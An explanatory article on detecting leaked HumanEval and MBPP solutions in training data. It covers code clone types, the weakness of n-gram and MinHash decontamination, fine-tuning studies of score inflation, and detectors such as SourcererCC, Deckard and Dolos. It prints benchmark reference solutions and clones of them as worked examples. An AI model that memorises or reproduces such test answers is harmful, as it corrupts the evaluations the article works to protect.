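# Finding leaked coding-benchmark solutions in training data with semantic and cross-language code clone detection

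## How can a benchmark's solutions sit in training data unnoticed?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The measurement is fair only if the model has not already been trained on the answers. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to rule out because developers gather the training corpus, the text and code on which they train a model, largely from the public internet, where the benchmarks are also available.

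Researchers usually look for contamination by searching the corpus for strings that also occur in the benchmark. This works well for prose copied word for word but badly for code, because a programmer can rename variables, restructure a program or translate it into another language until almost none of its text is left, without changing what it does. Software engineers call such copies code clones. They have sorted them into types since at least 1993, and have built detectors that compare the structure or behaviour of programs instead of their wording. Researchers have recently begun to use those detectors on training corpora.

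### Tasks, reference solutions and tests

Two small examples show what a coding benchmark contains. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each has a function's name and inputs, a short description of what the function should do, a correct program (the reference solution) and tests (7.7 on average). *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers wrote its 974 tasks, each with a description, a Python function and three tests. The median solution is five lines long.

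One MBPP task asks for a function to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other or not". Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, print its reference solution. The first line, `def test_distinct(data):`, names the function and its input, and the other four do the work:

```python
    if len(data) == len(set(data)):
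        return True
    else:
        return False;
```

A Python set keeps only one copy of each value, so the list and its set have the same length exactly when no number repeats. A test for this function has the form `assert test_distinct([1, 5, 7, 9]) == True`. To score a model, researchers give it the description, run the program it writes, and count the task as solved if every test passes. Chen and colleagues draw n programs per task and count the number c that pass. For each task, they compute the chance that at least one of k programs chosen at random from the n passes, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average this chance over the tasks. For k = 1, the chance for each task is c/n.

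Earlier researchers often graded a program by how closely its text resembled the reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected this method, arguing that a vast number of programs are equivalent to the reference solution but look nothing like it. When they scored the output of their own model, Codex, for textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Researchers accepted this argument for grading programs, but most still compared text when looking for leaked solutions.

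Benchmark tests check only a program's output, so a model can pass by recalling a leaked solution from training instead of working it out. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) gave one commercial system HumanEval prompts that they had deliberately shortened until they were too vague to specify the task. The system still produced the exact reference solution. Scores based on recalled solutions are a poor guide to how a model will do on unpublished tasks.

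Solutions get into a corpus by several routes. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because the code-hosting site GitHub already held answers to many existing ones, including more than ten public repositories of solutions to Codeforces programming contests. Publishing the new problems as the HumanEval benchmark ended that protection. Three years later, Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were plain copies of the dataset. The same researchers describe two less visible routes. Developers train models on synthetic examples written by other models, and these can closely resemble benchmark tasks. Also, when outsiders run a benchmark through a company's paid service, the company may later select training data from those requests, including paraphrased or reformatted versions of the problems.

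Translations are also public. HumanEval-X, one of the test sets listed in *PrivCode++* (2026), consists of the HumanEval problems rewritten by hand for Java, JavaScript, C++, Go and other languages. A developer could delete every Python copy of HumanEval and still train a model on all its solutions in another language.

Some MBPP solutions may have been online before the benchmark existed, because Austin and colleagues allowed their crowdworkers to consult the internet. For example, the tutorial site w3resource has an exercise page, *Unique Numbers Check*, with a nearly identical description to an MBPP task and a function with the same name, parameter and central line as the MBPP solution. The page has no date, so it could be the source of the task or a copy of it. Either way, a training corpus that includes the page contains the answer.

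### How the usual checks work

Lexical matching finds copies by looking for strings of characters or words that two texts share. The most common form is n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. With n = 13, the developer lists every run of 13 consecutive words in the benchmark item and flags any training document that contains at least one of them. The developer then either deletes the document or excludes the affected item from the reported score.

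Substring matching compares characters instead of words. It takes a string of, say, 50 characters from the benchmark item and searches the corpus for it. Often it first deletes spaces and symbols so that differences in layout do not matter.

MinHash estimates how similar two whole documents are without comparing them in full. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping runs of words or symbols. The similarity of two sets A and B is their Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A hash function assigns every run a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Ignoring the rare case where two runs receive the same number, these smallest numbers match exactly when the lowest-numbered run in the combined set appears in both documents. The probability of that is the Jaccard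 index. With a hundred different hash functions, the fraction of smallest numbers that match gives a fair estimate of the index from only a hundred numbers per document. A typical rule flags pairs with an estimate above 0.8.

MinHash can miss benchmark solutions because it compares whole documents, and in training code a document is usually a file. Riddell and colleagues point out that a file may hold many functions, and the others can hide a match with the one that matters. The MBPP solution above has 23 different runs of three symbols. If a file with 1,000 different runs contains a perfect copy of it, the Jaccard index is 23/1,000, or 0.023, far below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

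Austin and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing lines. For each reference solution, they found the training document with the most identical lines, ignoring spaces at both ends of a line and excluding lines that occur more than twice in MBPP. Only 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%) had more than half of their lines in common with the corpus, so they concluded that overlap was minimal. But they also note that two programs can do the same thing with very little n-gram overlap, for example if their variable names differ. The 3.3% therefore covers only line-by-line copying and leaves out rewritten copies.

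### What developers disclose

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) surveys how the developers of nine model releases say they checked training data for benchmark contamination. Every named method is lexical. GPT-3, Qwen, Qwen 2.5-Math and Olmo 3 used matching runs of 13 words, DeepSeek-R1 used 10, and Claude Opus 4.5 used 20, together with exact and substring matching. OpenAI reported substring matching for GPT-4, and the survey lists exact matching for Llama 3. No developer in the survey reported using MinHash for this check. Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but did not name the method or give any detail. For newer releases, developers often omit the subject or refer back to older releases.

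Semantic duplicates are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach how to solve it. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published decontamination methods on them, no single method removed more than 6.5%, though companies may do more than they publish. Public auditing has also relied on string matching. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a website that reports contamination rates for benchmarks in open corpora, accompanies a paper on exact n-gram search.

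The 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show some progress in checking for contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on contamination in SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software, and in two image-based benchmarks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of that section, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each repair with the reference repair and estimate the probability that the new model had memorised it. Verbatim code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while overlap that any competent programmer would produce counted for little. A companion summary, *Section 6*, reports that the SWE-bench results held up at every threshold. This is a more careful test than matching 13-word windows. But it examines the model's output and not the training corpus,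 so a model that had learned from a rewritten solution and answered in its own wording could well pass.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had no contamination heading in its table of contents. Both cards describe how training data was cleaned in the same general terms, as methods "including deduplication and classification". Neither description mentions searching for rewritten or translated code.

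The September card's summary of results omits HumanEval and MBPP and uses larger, newer coding tests. Newer benchmarks leak too. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, note that OpenAI stopped evaluating models on the widely used SWE-bench Verified in 2026, partly because it had contaminated the training of leading models. HumanEval and MBPP remain the easiest benchmarks for studying leakage because their solutions are short enough to analyze by hand.

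### Five copies of one function

Software engineers commonly sort clones, pieces of code that are the same or similar under a stated definition, into four types. In the version that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote, a Type-1 clone is identical except for white space, layout and comments. A Type-1 clone of the MBPP solution might keep the first line as it stands and squeeze the other four into two:

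```python
    if len( data )==len( set( data ) ): return True
    else: return False;
```

A Type-2 clone may also differ in its names and literal values. This one is real. Riddell and colleagues found it in The Stack, a large public collection of open-source code from which the makers had already removed string matches for MBPP and HumanEval. It starts with `def is_simple(graph):` and goes on:

```python
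    if len(graph) == len(set(graph)):
        return 1.0
    else:
        return 0.0
```

Python treats 1.0 as equal to `True` and 0.0 as equal to `False`, so this function would pass a test like the one shown earlier if it had the right name. A plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure, scored the pair 93 out of 100.

In a Type-3 clone someone has added, changed or removed whole statements:

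```python
def test_distinct(data):
    unique = set(data)
    if len(data) == len(unique):
        return True
    return False
```

A Type-4 clone, or semantic clone, does the same job with different code. This one sorts the list and compares neighbours, since equal numbers end up side by side:

```python
def all_unique(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    for i in range(len(ordered) - 1):
        if ordered[i] == ordered[i + 1]:
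            return False
    return True
```

Finally, a cross-language clone is a pair whose two members are in different programming languages. In Java the solution might read:

```java
static boolean testDistinct(List<Integer> data) {
    if (data.size() == new HashSet<>(data).size()) {
        return true;
    } else {
        return false;
    }
}
```

The Java version follows the original step for step, but it fits none of the first three clone types because they are defined for programs that share a grammar.

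The boundaries between clone types are less clear than in the examples. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul stress that no definition of a clone is generally accepted. The usual definitions set no limit on how many statements can change before a Type-3 clone becomes a Type-4 clone, and only some authors require Type-4 clones to differ in syntax. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are strictly functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every allowed input.

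The two common checks flag a shared run of 13 words or 50 characters. The original has only 11 words when split at spaces, so a strict 13-word check cannot flag even a perfect copy of the solution that appears without other text. A more lenient check might accept a match of all 11 words, but none of the five copies matches all 11. If the 50-character check deletes spaces and symbols and ignores capitalization, the original has 63 letters left to compare.

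| Copy | Clone type | Longest run of words shared with the original (of 11) | Longest run of characters shared (of 63) | 13-word check | 50-character check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted | Type-1 | 5 | 63 | misses | finds |
| Renamed | Type-2 | 2 | 10 | misses | misses |
| Edited | Type-3 | 3 | 19 | misses | misses |
| Sorts and compares | Type-4 | 2 | 11 | misses | misses |
| Java | cross-language | 1 | 25 | misses | misses |

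The check catches only the reformatted copy, and adding a short comment between that copy's first two lines makes the check miss it too. The copy is still a Type-1 clone, but the longest shared stretch drops to 44 characters.

The result also depends on how the program splits the text. If every bracket and colon counts as a separate word, the original has 27 words, and a 13-word window catches the reformatted copy. It still misses the other two, because the renamed copy shares at most six words in a row with the original and the edited copy at most eight. MinHash does no better, even on functions cut out of their files. With runs of three of these words, the Jaccard index is about 0.29 for the renamed copy and 0.35 for the edited one, even though the renamed copy has exactly the same structure as the original.

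A check might find a copy by its task description even if it misses the code. The task description has 17 words, enough for a 13-word window, but the description on the w3resource page shares only nine consecutive words with it, or 45 characters. The longest stretch of shared code is 19 characters because the page has explanatory comments between the lines, and 48 with the comments removed. The 50-character check would therefore miss both the description and the code.

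A shorter window can raise recall, the share of true matches that a check flags, but lower precision, the share of flagged items that are true matches. On the five copies, the 50-character check has a recall of one in five and perfect precision. A ten-character check has perfect recall, because every copy shares at least ten characters in a row with the original. In the renamed copy, however, those ten characters are "elsereturn", which is `else: return` without the colon and space. A check that accepts this match would also flag a vast number of unrelated Python files, so its precision would be very low.

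Lexical checks can also wrongly match programs that do different things. If `==` is changed to `!=` in the MBPP solution, the function returns the wrong answer for every list, but the two versions are identical to a check that deletes symbols. Matton and colleagues make the same point about task descriptions, noting that a request to return true if a string is a float differs by one word from a request to return true if it is a verb.

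An alternative to searching for shared strings is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts or programs so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Matton and colleagues used it to compare HumanEval's prompts with two popular synthetic training sets and found close neighbours for a great many prompts. They could not tell whether the benchmark had leaked into those sets or whether the similarity arose because the number of possible short, self-contained programming exercises is limited.

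## Does a translated or rewritten solution in training raise a model's score?

A rewritten or translated solution in a training corpus distorts a benchmark score only if the model can use it when attempting the original task. Researchers have tested this mainly by fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model further on a small, chosen dataset that includes altered solutions, then measure how much the score changes. In one case it changed by 45 percentage points. It is less clear what the model learns from these solutions, or how much of the effect would remain if they were scattered through trillions of words of other text.

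### Fine-tuning on altered copies of HumanEval

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct test on code in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They made a Python version of HumanEval with a different coding style, names and implementation, and also translated the benchmark into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama, an open code model from Meta, on these versions and tested them on the original Python tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

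| Fine-tuning data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Solutions in C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Solutions in all five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| Rewritten Python solutions | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| The test set itself | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 at the time, so a small model trained on rewritten answers could overtake it. All these models are now far out of date, but the differences between the rows are still informative. The C solutions contain no Python, so neither model could have gained by reproducing them, yet the smaller one still solved about 21 more of the 164 tasks after training on them. The larger model gained more than the smaller one from the rewritten Python (45.1 points against 34.8) but no more from the C.

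Training on five languages produced more than twice the gain of training on C alone. Yang, Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of languages, which they argue helps a model connect programs that do the same job. But training on five languages also gave the model five solutions per task instead of one, and the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of more solutions.

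The experiment also had no held-back tasks to test whether the model had improved in general, because every HumanEval task was in the fine-tuning data in some form. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a model on a similar amount of unrelated code for comparison. Some of each gain may therefore come from training on short, self-contained functions in general rather than from leaked answers.

### Seen and unseen halves of MBPP

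Spiesberger and colleagues made both comparisons in 2026, using MBPP. They split the 427 tasks in the benchmark's cleaned-up version in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with published training data, on copies of one half, and tested it on the original tasks from both halves. One run used exact copies. Another used semantic duplicates, for which Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased each task description five times and wrote five alternative Python solutions. Each solution had to pass the task's tests and differ sufficiently in its text from the others. A third run used no copies, only the items in Olmo's own fine-tuning data that had the highest cosine similarity to MBPP tasks without being duplicates. The researchers also tested on HumanEval, a related benchmark on which they did not expect a gain.

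| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Rewritten Python copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items that are not copies | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on exact copies raised the score on seen tasks by 16.6 points but had little effect on unseen tasks. Rewritten copies raised the score on unseen tasks almost as much as on seen ones, by 7.2 points compared with 8.7. Similar items that were not copies raised the score by only 2.4 points, so topic similarity does not explain the rise.

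On a test of this length, chance typically shifts each score by between three and four points (the standard error). If the scores are independent, the gain from exact copies on seen tasks is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gain from rewritten copies on unseen tasks is only 1.5 times that error. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, but on the published figures this second gain is suggestive at best. The baseline was also contaminated, since the same researchers found semantic duplicates of every MBPP test task already in Olmo's corpus.

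Developers who find a leaked task often leave it out of the reported score. This works for exact copies because their effect is largely confined to the leaked tasks. But if rewritten copies raise the score on the remaining tasks by nearly as much as on the leaked ones, the reported score would still be inflated.

Most surprisingly, training on rewritten MBPP solutions raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. The way Claude wrote those solutions may explain this. The prompt asked for an original, insightful comment above every line of code, so the training data explained each step before the code that carried it out. The data also included five approaches to each task, whereas exact copies include only one. Either feature could make a model better at short Python problems in general, and the corpus items in the third run did not share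 these features by design. Fine-tuning on equally well-commented solutions to tasks outside MBPP would settle whether they explain the gain, but Spiesberger and colleagues did not include such a run.

They also tested a more realistic share of duplicates, though not on code. They estimated from their search of Olmo's training data that about 4 in 10,000 examples duplicate any given MBPP task. They reproduced that rate with MuSR, a benchmark of murder-mystery puzzles, by mixing four rewritten versions of each of 125 puzzles into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than the same models trained on a clean set. For Olmo, part of that gap arose because the model trained on the clean set got worse.

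The rate is realistic for each puzzle but not necessarily for the whole benchmark, because all 125 puzzles leaked at once and duplicates made up 5% of the data. MuSR puzzles also come from a single generator and share a structure, which probably makes it easy for a model to apply what it learns from one puzzle to another. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, rewritten copies barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than eight points. The MuSR figure therefore may not apply to coding tasks.

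### Memory, the task or the style?

Training on a copy of a solution could raise a model's score in three ways. The model could memorize the text, which should help only with the leaked tasks, and only while their wording stays the same. It could learn how to solve a particular task, which should help even when the copy looks different, but only with that task. Or it could learn the usual length, wording and form of the benchmark's answers, which should help with unseen tasks too.

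The MBPP result and a larger experiment in mathematics both suggest that models mostly memorize exact copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on corpora that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With enough copies, the score reached its ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the score fell back to that of an uncontaminated model, near zero. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could hardly do mathematics, so they relied mostly on memory. A more capable model might learn more from the same text.

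The results for rewritten copies are harder to interpret. In the MBPP experiment, the seen tasks gained only 1.5 points more than the unseen ones. Chance could easily produce that difference, so there is no good evidence that the model learned the answers to particular tasks. The results fit better with the model having learned habits that help on MBPP, but those habits should not have helped so much on HumanEval unless both benchmarks favor much the same ones. General improvement at writing short Python functions would explain all three scores.

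Olmo gained 11.7 points on HumanEval without any deliberate training on HumanEval solutions. In the 2023 results, CodeLlama 7B gained 12.8 points from training on HumanEval solutions in C. The comparison is loose because the models and training data differ, but it shows that a gain of this size can occur without leaked solutions. The five-language result, with gains of 26.9 and 31.1 points, is therefore better evidence that translated solutions raise scores, though that experiment had no held-out tasks. The evidence for rewritten Python solutions is stronger, because practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 36.0 to 81.1.

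### Solutions without their task descriptions

Training data often contains a solution without the benchmark's description. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, examined whether such partial leaks affect a model's score. LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion) were too large for them to retrain, so they built tests from the models' published training data. To test a leak of the solution alone, they took 100 functions from the data and wrote new descriptions for them. To test a leak of both solution and description, they chose 100 functions that had a usable description directly above them in the data. In both cases, they compared each model's score with its score on the same items after changing some of the names.

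On code generation, complete leaks raised the scores by 5.6% to 21.8%. These are relative changes in how closely the text of the generated code resembled the reference solution, not in how many programs passed their tests. Leaking only the output did not help significantly. The team also looked for functions that appeared in the corpus in two languages, such as Python and Java, but in separate files. The models translated these no better than the renamed versions.

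For clones, the evidence from Yang, Lin and colleagues does not support their conclusion that developers need not spend effort removing partial leaks. Their "uncontaminated" items are renamed versions of functions in the training data, which makes them Type-2 clones of leaked code. The experiment therefore measures how much better a model does on an exact copy than on a renamed one. If a leaked function helped equally with both, the difference would be zero, and the leak would look harmless even though it had raised both scores.

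### Rewriting the test instead of cleaning the corpus

The same difficulty affects a popular countermeasure, which is to leave the training data alone and refactor the test code without changing what it does. If a model has merely memorised the original, its score should drop. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, tried this on a sample of Python functions from 2021, old enough for the study's eight models to have trained on them. They removed the last statement of each function and asked the models to restore it.

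Exchanging `for` and `while` loops raised every model's score by between 1.7 and 11.4 points. Replacing variable names with synonyms changed scores by between −1.4 and +3.7 points. Adding code to measure time or memory use was the only change that lowered every score, by between 1.9 and 15.9 points.

The models may still have memorised some solutions. Cao and colleagues trained no models themselves and inferred exposure from dates. The functions in the loop group also had higher complexity scores than the originals, which suggests that the group contained only functions with loops and was therefore a different set of tasks. Differences in difficulty can easily hide an effect of exposure. For example, all eight models did better on functions written after October 2023, which they could not have seen, than on those from 2021. Even a fair test of this kind would miss any knowledge that survives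 rewriting, because we would expect a stable score on refactored tasks both from a model that never saw the solutions and from one that learned from them thoroughly.

### Transfer between programming languages

Whether a leaked Java solution helps with a Python task depends on how well a model transfers knowledge between languages, and recent results on this are mixed. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1 by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for programs that passed their tests. Training in Go, PHP or Ruby improved the model's score in that language. Training in a different language brought little improvement in these three and sometimes made the model worse.

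The results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the same problems solved in several languages. They compared three datasets, each with 142,000 solutions to the same 3,111 problems. One used a single language, another used eight languages but solved each problem in only one of them, and the third solved every problem in all eight. The third dataset generally led to the best transfer in the later reinforcement learning. It also brought the model's internal representations of equivalent programs closer together, even in languages missing from the fine-tuning data.

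Wu and colleagues studied the transfer of a skill rather than of leaked answers, but their result suggests that the harm from a translated solution can vary between models. A model taught that programs in different languages correspond may gain more from a leaked translation than CodeLlama did in 2023. This would also fit the advantage of five languages over C alone, though nobody has tested it with leaked benchmark solutions.

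The language of the leaked solution may also matter. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) compared how three code models represent programs in different languages. They found clusters of related languages but no single language central to them all. Python held a special position because of its closeness to English descriptions. The 2023 figure for C is therefore a poor guide to how a leaked solution in Java or Go would affect a model's score.

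### One copy in a vast corpus

Fine-tuning on a test set is an extreme form of exposure because the model sees little else, usually several times over, immediately before the test. CodeLlama, for example, got a perfect score after training on HumanEval itself. Such experiments can show that an altered copy contains something a model can use, but not how much effect one copy has among trillions of words, seen months before the model is finished.

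The MATH experiment comes closer because Schaeffer and colleagues put the copies into the original training corpus. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. But even a single copy lowered the model's loss on the test set (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) below the level that the researchers estimated unlimited clean training could reach. So a model can get better at predicting a leaked solution with far fewer copies than it needs to produce one.

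Even that single copy was a large share of the training data by current standards. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so one copy made up roughly one token in 4,900. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the size that Spiesberger and colleagues give for some Llama 4 runs, it would make up one in 21 million. If the effect depends on the test set's share of the corpus, a corpus that large would need more than 400,000 copies to match the share at which scores jumped.

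The share may not be the only thing that matters, however. In the same experiment, larger models benefited more from a given number of copies, and today's leading models have far more than 344 million parameters. Short solutions are also easier to reproduce than long ones when the model samples its output with some randomness, and the median MBPP solution has five lines. A single copy is also unrealistic for a popular benchmark, since Matton and colleagues found every HumanEval prompt on GitHub at least 43 times.

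The effect of a leak also depends on the training that follows it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that additional training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Yang, Lin and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-2, a model small enough for them to train from scratch with test items deliberately included. When tested immediately, it produced code much closer to the reference solutions than an uncontaminated model did. After fine-tuning on up to 100,000 other examples, the difference was no longer significant. A copy is therefore likely to matter far more in the last stages of training, where datasets are small and little training follows to dilute its effect, than in the pretraining corpus.

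## How do clone detectors compare two programs in the same language?

To find rewritten solutions in a corpus, a detector must ignore changes a programmer can make without affecting what the code does. String matching ignores too few of these changes, so it misses altered copies, but a detector that ignores too many starts to match unrelated programs.

*Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques* (Roy and Cordy, 2008) sorts detectors into four groups by how they represent a program: as text, tokens, a syntax tree, or a graph of its data and control flow. The string checks described earlier belong to the text group. Most tools in the other groups come from software maintenance, where a developer who fixes a bug in one piece of code wants to find every copy of that code. Their usual settings suit that job, but some are a poor fit for five-line benchmark solutions.

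### Token methods

A token is the smallest unit of a program that has meaning to a compiler, such as a keyword, name, number or bracket. Splitting a program into tokens removes its layout and usually its comments.

*CCFinder* (Kamiya, Kusumoto and Inoue, 2002) also removes names. According to Roy and Cordy, it joins the tokens of all files into one long sequence and replaces each name or constant with a general token for its role. It then finds repeated runs of tokens using a suffix tree, an index in which identical runs share a branch. Two pieces of code match if they share a long enough run, and matches are not given a graded score.

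With N for a name and K for a constant, the MBPP solution becomes:

```
def N ( N ) : if N ( N ) == N ( N ( N ) ) : return K else : return K ;
```

The renamed copy gives the same sequence without the final semicolon, provided the tool treats `True` and `1.0` alike as constants. The two share 26 tokens in a row. The edited copy shares at most nine in a row, because the new line and the missing `else` break up the sequence. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Benchmarking of Multilingual Code Clone Detector*, report that CCFinderSW, a later tool in the series, has the same weakness and cannot detect most Type-3 clones.

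Clone detectors can also miss short solutions. Roy and Cordy list a minimum match of 30 tokens for CCFinder, and the whole MBPP solution has 27. At that setting, the tool would miss even an exact copy of the function if it appeared on its own.

SourcererCC, which Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, designed to find Type-3 clones in very large collections, makes the opposite choice. It keeps the names and ignores the order. It treats each block of code as a bag of tokens, a list that records how often each token occurs but not where. The bag holds keywords, names and literal values but no operators. Two blocks A and B count as clones if

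|A ∩ B| ≥ ⌈θ · max(|A|, |B|)⌉,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of tokens they share, counting repeats, θ is a threshold such as 0.8, and the outer brackets mean rounding up.

The tool was written for Java, C and C#, but its rule is easy to apply to Python by hand. The MBPP solution has 14 such tokens. The edited copy has 15, and 13 of them also occur in the original. The threshold is 12, so the rule detects this copy. The renamed copy shares only eight of its 14 tokens, which is below the same threshold, so the rule misses it. The sorting version shares seven of 23, so the rule misses it too.

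To avoid comparing every pair of blocks, SourcererCC sorts the tokens in each bag from rarest to most common. If two bags of five tokens share at least four, their first two tokens must have at least one in common. In general, bags of t tokens that share at least i must have a match among their first t − i + 1. The tool therefore indexes only those first tokens and skips any pair without a match. When it finds a match, it adds the matches so far to the number of tokens left in whichever bag has fewer remaining. This total is the highest overlap the pair could reach, and the tool drops the pair if it is too low. Names specific to one project are usually the rarest tokens, so the tool may well discard a renamed copy before fully comparing it.

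Zhu and colleagues combine this overlap rule with a parser in their tool, MSCCD. The parser divides a file into nested blocks, such as classes, functions and loops, and the tool makes a bag for each. This helps with benchmark solutions because MSCCD can compare a single function even if the file contains a hundred others.

### Tree methods

In a syntax tree, `len(data)` has a node for the call and, below it, one node each for `len` and `data`. A detector can compare two trees exactly by finding the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, but this takes too long for large collections of programs.

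CloneDR, an early tree-based tool, scores two trees as 2H / (2H + L + R), where H is the number of nodes they share, L is the number found only in the first tree and R is the number found only in the second. *DECKARD* (Jiang, Misherghi and colleagues, 2007) simplifies the comparison further by counting how many nodes of each kind a tree contains. Its example is a pair of C loops that fill an array, one with zeros and the other with empty strings. Both loops contain six names, two literal values and one node of each of seven other kinds, so their counts are identical.

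Deckard works from the bottom of the tree upwards, adding up the counts of each node's children plus one for the node itself. It also adds up the counts of neighbouring subtrees, so that it can find a copied sequence of statements inside a larger block. It measures the difference between two lists of counts x and y as the Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². To save time, it uses a hash function that is likely to put similar lists in the same group, and compares only lists within a group.

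With a simplified set of node kinds, the Python examples give these counts:

| Node kind | Original and renamed | Edited | Sorts and compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Call | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Else | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assignment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| List index | 0 | 0 | 2 |
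| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 31 |

The distance from the original is 0 for the renamed copy, √6 (about 2.4) for the edited one, and √51 (about 7.1) for the sorting version.

Jiang and colleagues convert a required similarity s into a maximum distance of √(2(1 − s) · m), where m is the smaller of the two totals. The lowest similarity in their tests was 0.9, which allows a distance of only 1.9 here, so Deckard would miss the edited copy. CloneDR's formula gives 34/38, or 0.89, if nodes match by kind alone, which is also just under 0.9. Deckard would detect the edited copy if its required similarity were lowered to 0.83. It would miss the sorting version at any setting, because even a required similarity of zero allows a distance of only 6.

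Deckard also has a minimum size, which Jiang and colleagues set to 30 or 50 tokens in their tests. As with CCFinder, anyone searching for MBPP solutions would have to lower it.

### How Dolos works

Dolos is a free tool that teachers use to find copied programming homework. Riddell and colleagues used it to look for benchmark solutions in training data. Like Deckard, it parses each program into a tree, but it then writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens and looks for runs of tokens that the programs share. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

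Dolos first builds the syntax tree with a parser from tree-sitter, a project that has parsers for more than 130 languages. It then masks names, comments and the contents of strings, leaving only the kind of each node. It writes the nodes out in order, with brackets to show how they nest. For instance, `return True` becomes `( return_statement ( true ) )`, which counts as six tokens.

A smaller version is easier to follow by hand. Suppose the tool leaves out the brackets, uses the simplified node kinds from the table, and gives each kind a digit: function 1, name 2, if 3, comparison 4, call 5, return 6, constant 7, else 8 and assignment 9. The MBPP solution is then a sequence of 18 digits:

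```
1 2 2 3 4 5 2 2 5 2 5 2 2 6 7 8 6 7
```

Next, Dolos cuts the sequence into k-grams, overlapping runs of k tokens, and turns each into a number with a hash function. With k = 3, the three digits can simply be read as one number:

```
122 223 234 345 452 522 225 252 525 252 522 226 267 678 786 867
```

Each number can be computed quickly from the one before. For example, subtracting the leading 100 from 122, multiplying by ten and adding the next digit, 3, gives 223. Dolos uses this kind of rolling hash with much larger numbers.

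Keeping every number would take a lot of memory, so Dolos selects some of them as fingerprints. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to choose them by moving a window of w numbers along the sequence and keeping the smallest number in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The choice depends only on the numbers in the window, so identical stretches of code lead to identical choices wherever they occur. If Dolos kept every fourth number instead, adding a line near the top of the program could change which later numbers it kept, because they would all change position.

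With w = 4, the first window contains 122, 223, 234 and 345, and the tool keeps the smallest, 122. It keeps 223 from the second window and 234 from the third. The fourth window contains 345, 452, 522 and 225, and its smallest number, 225, is also the smallest in the next three windows. The tool keeps seven of the sixteen numbers in total: 122, 223, 234, 225, 252, 226 and 267.

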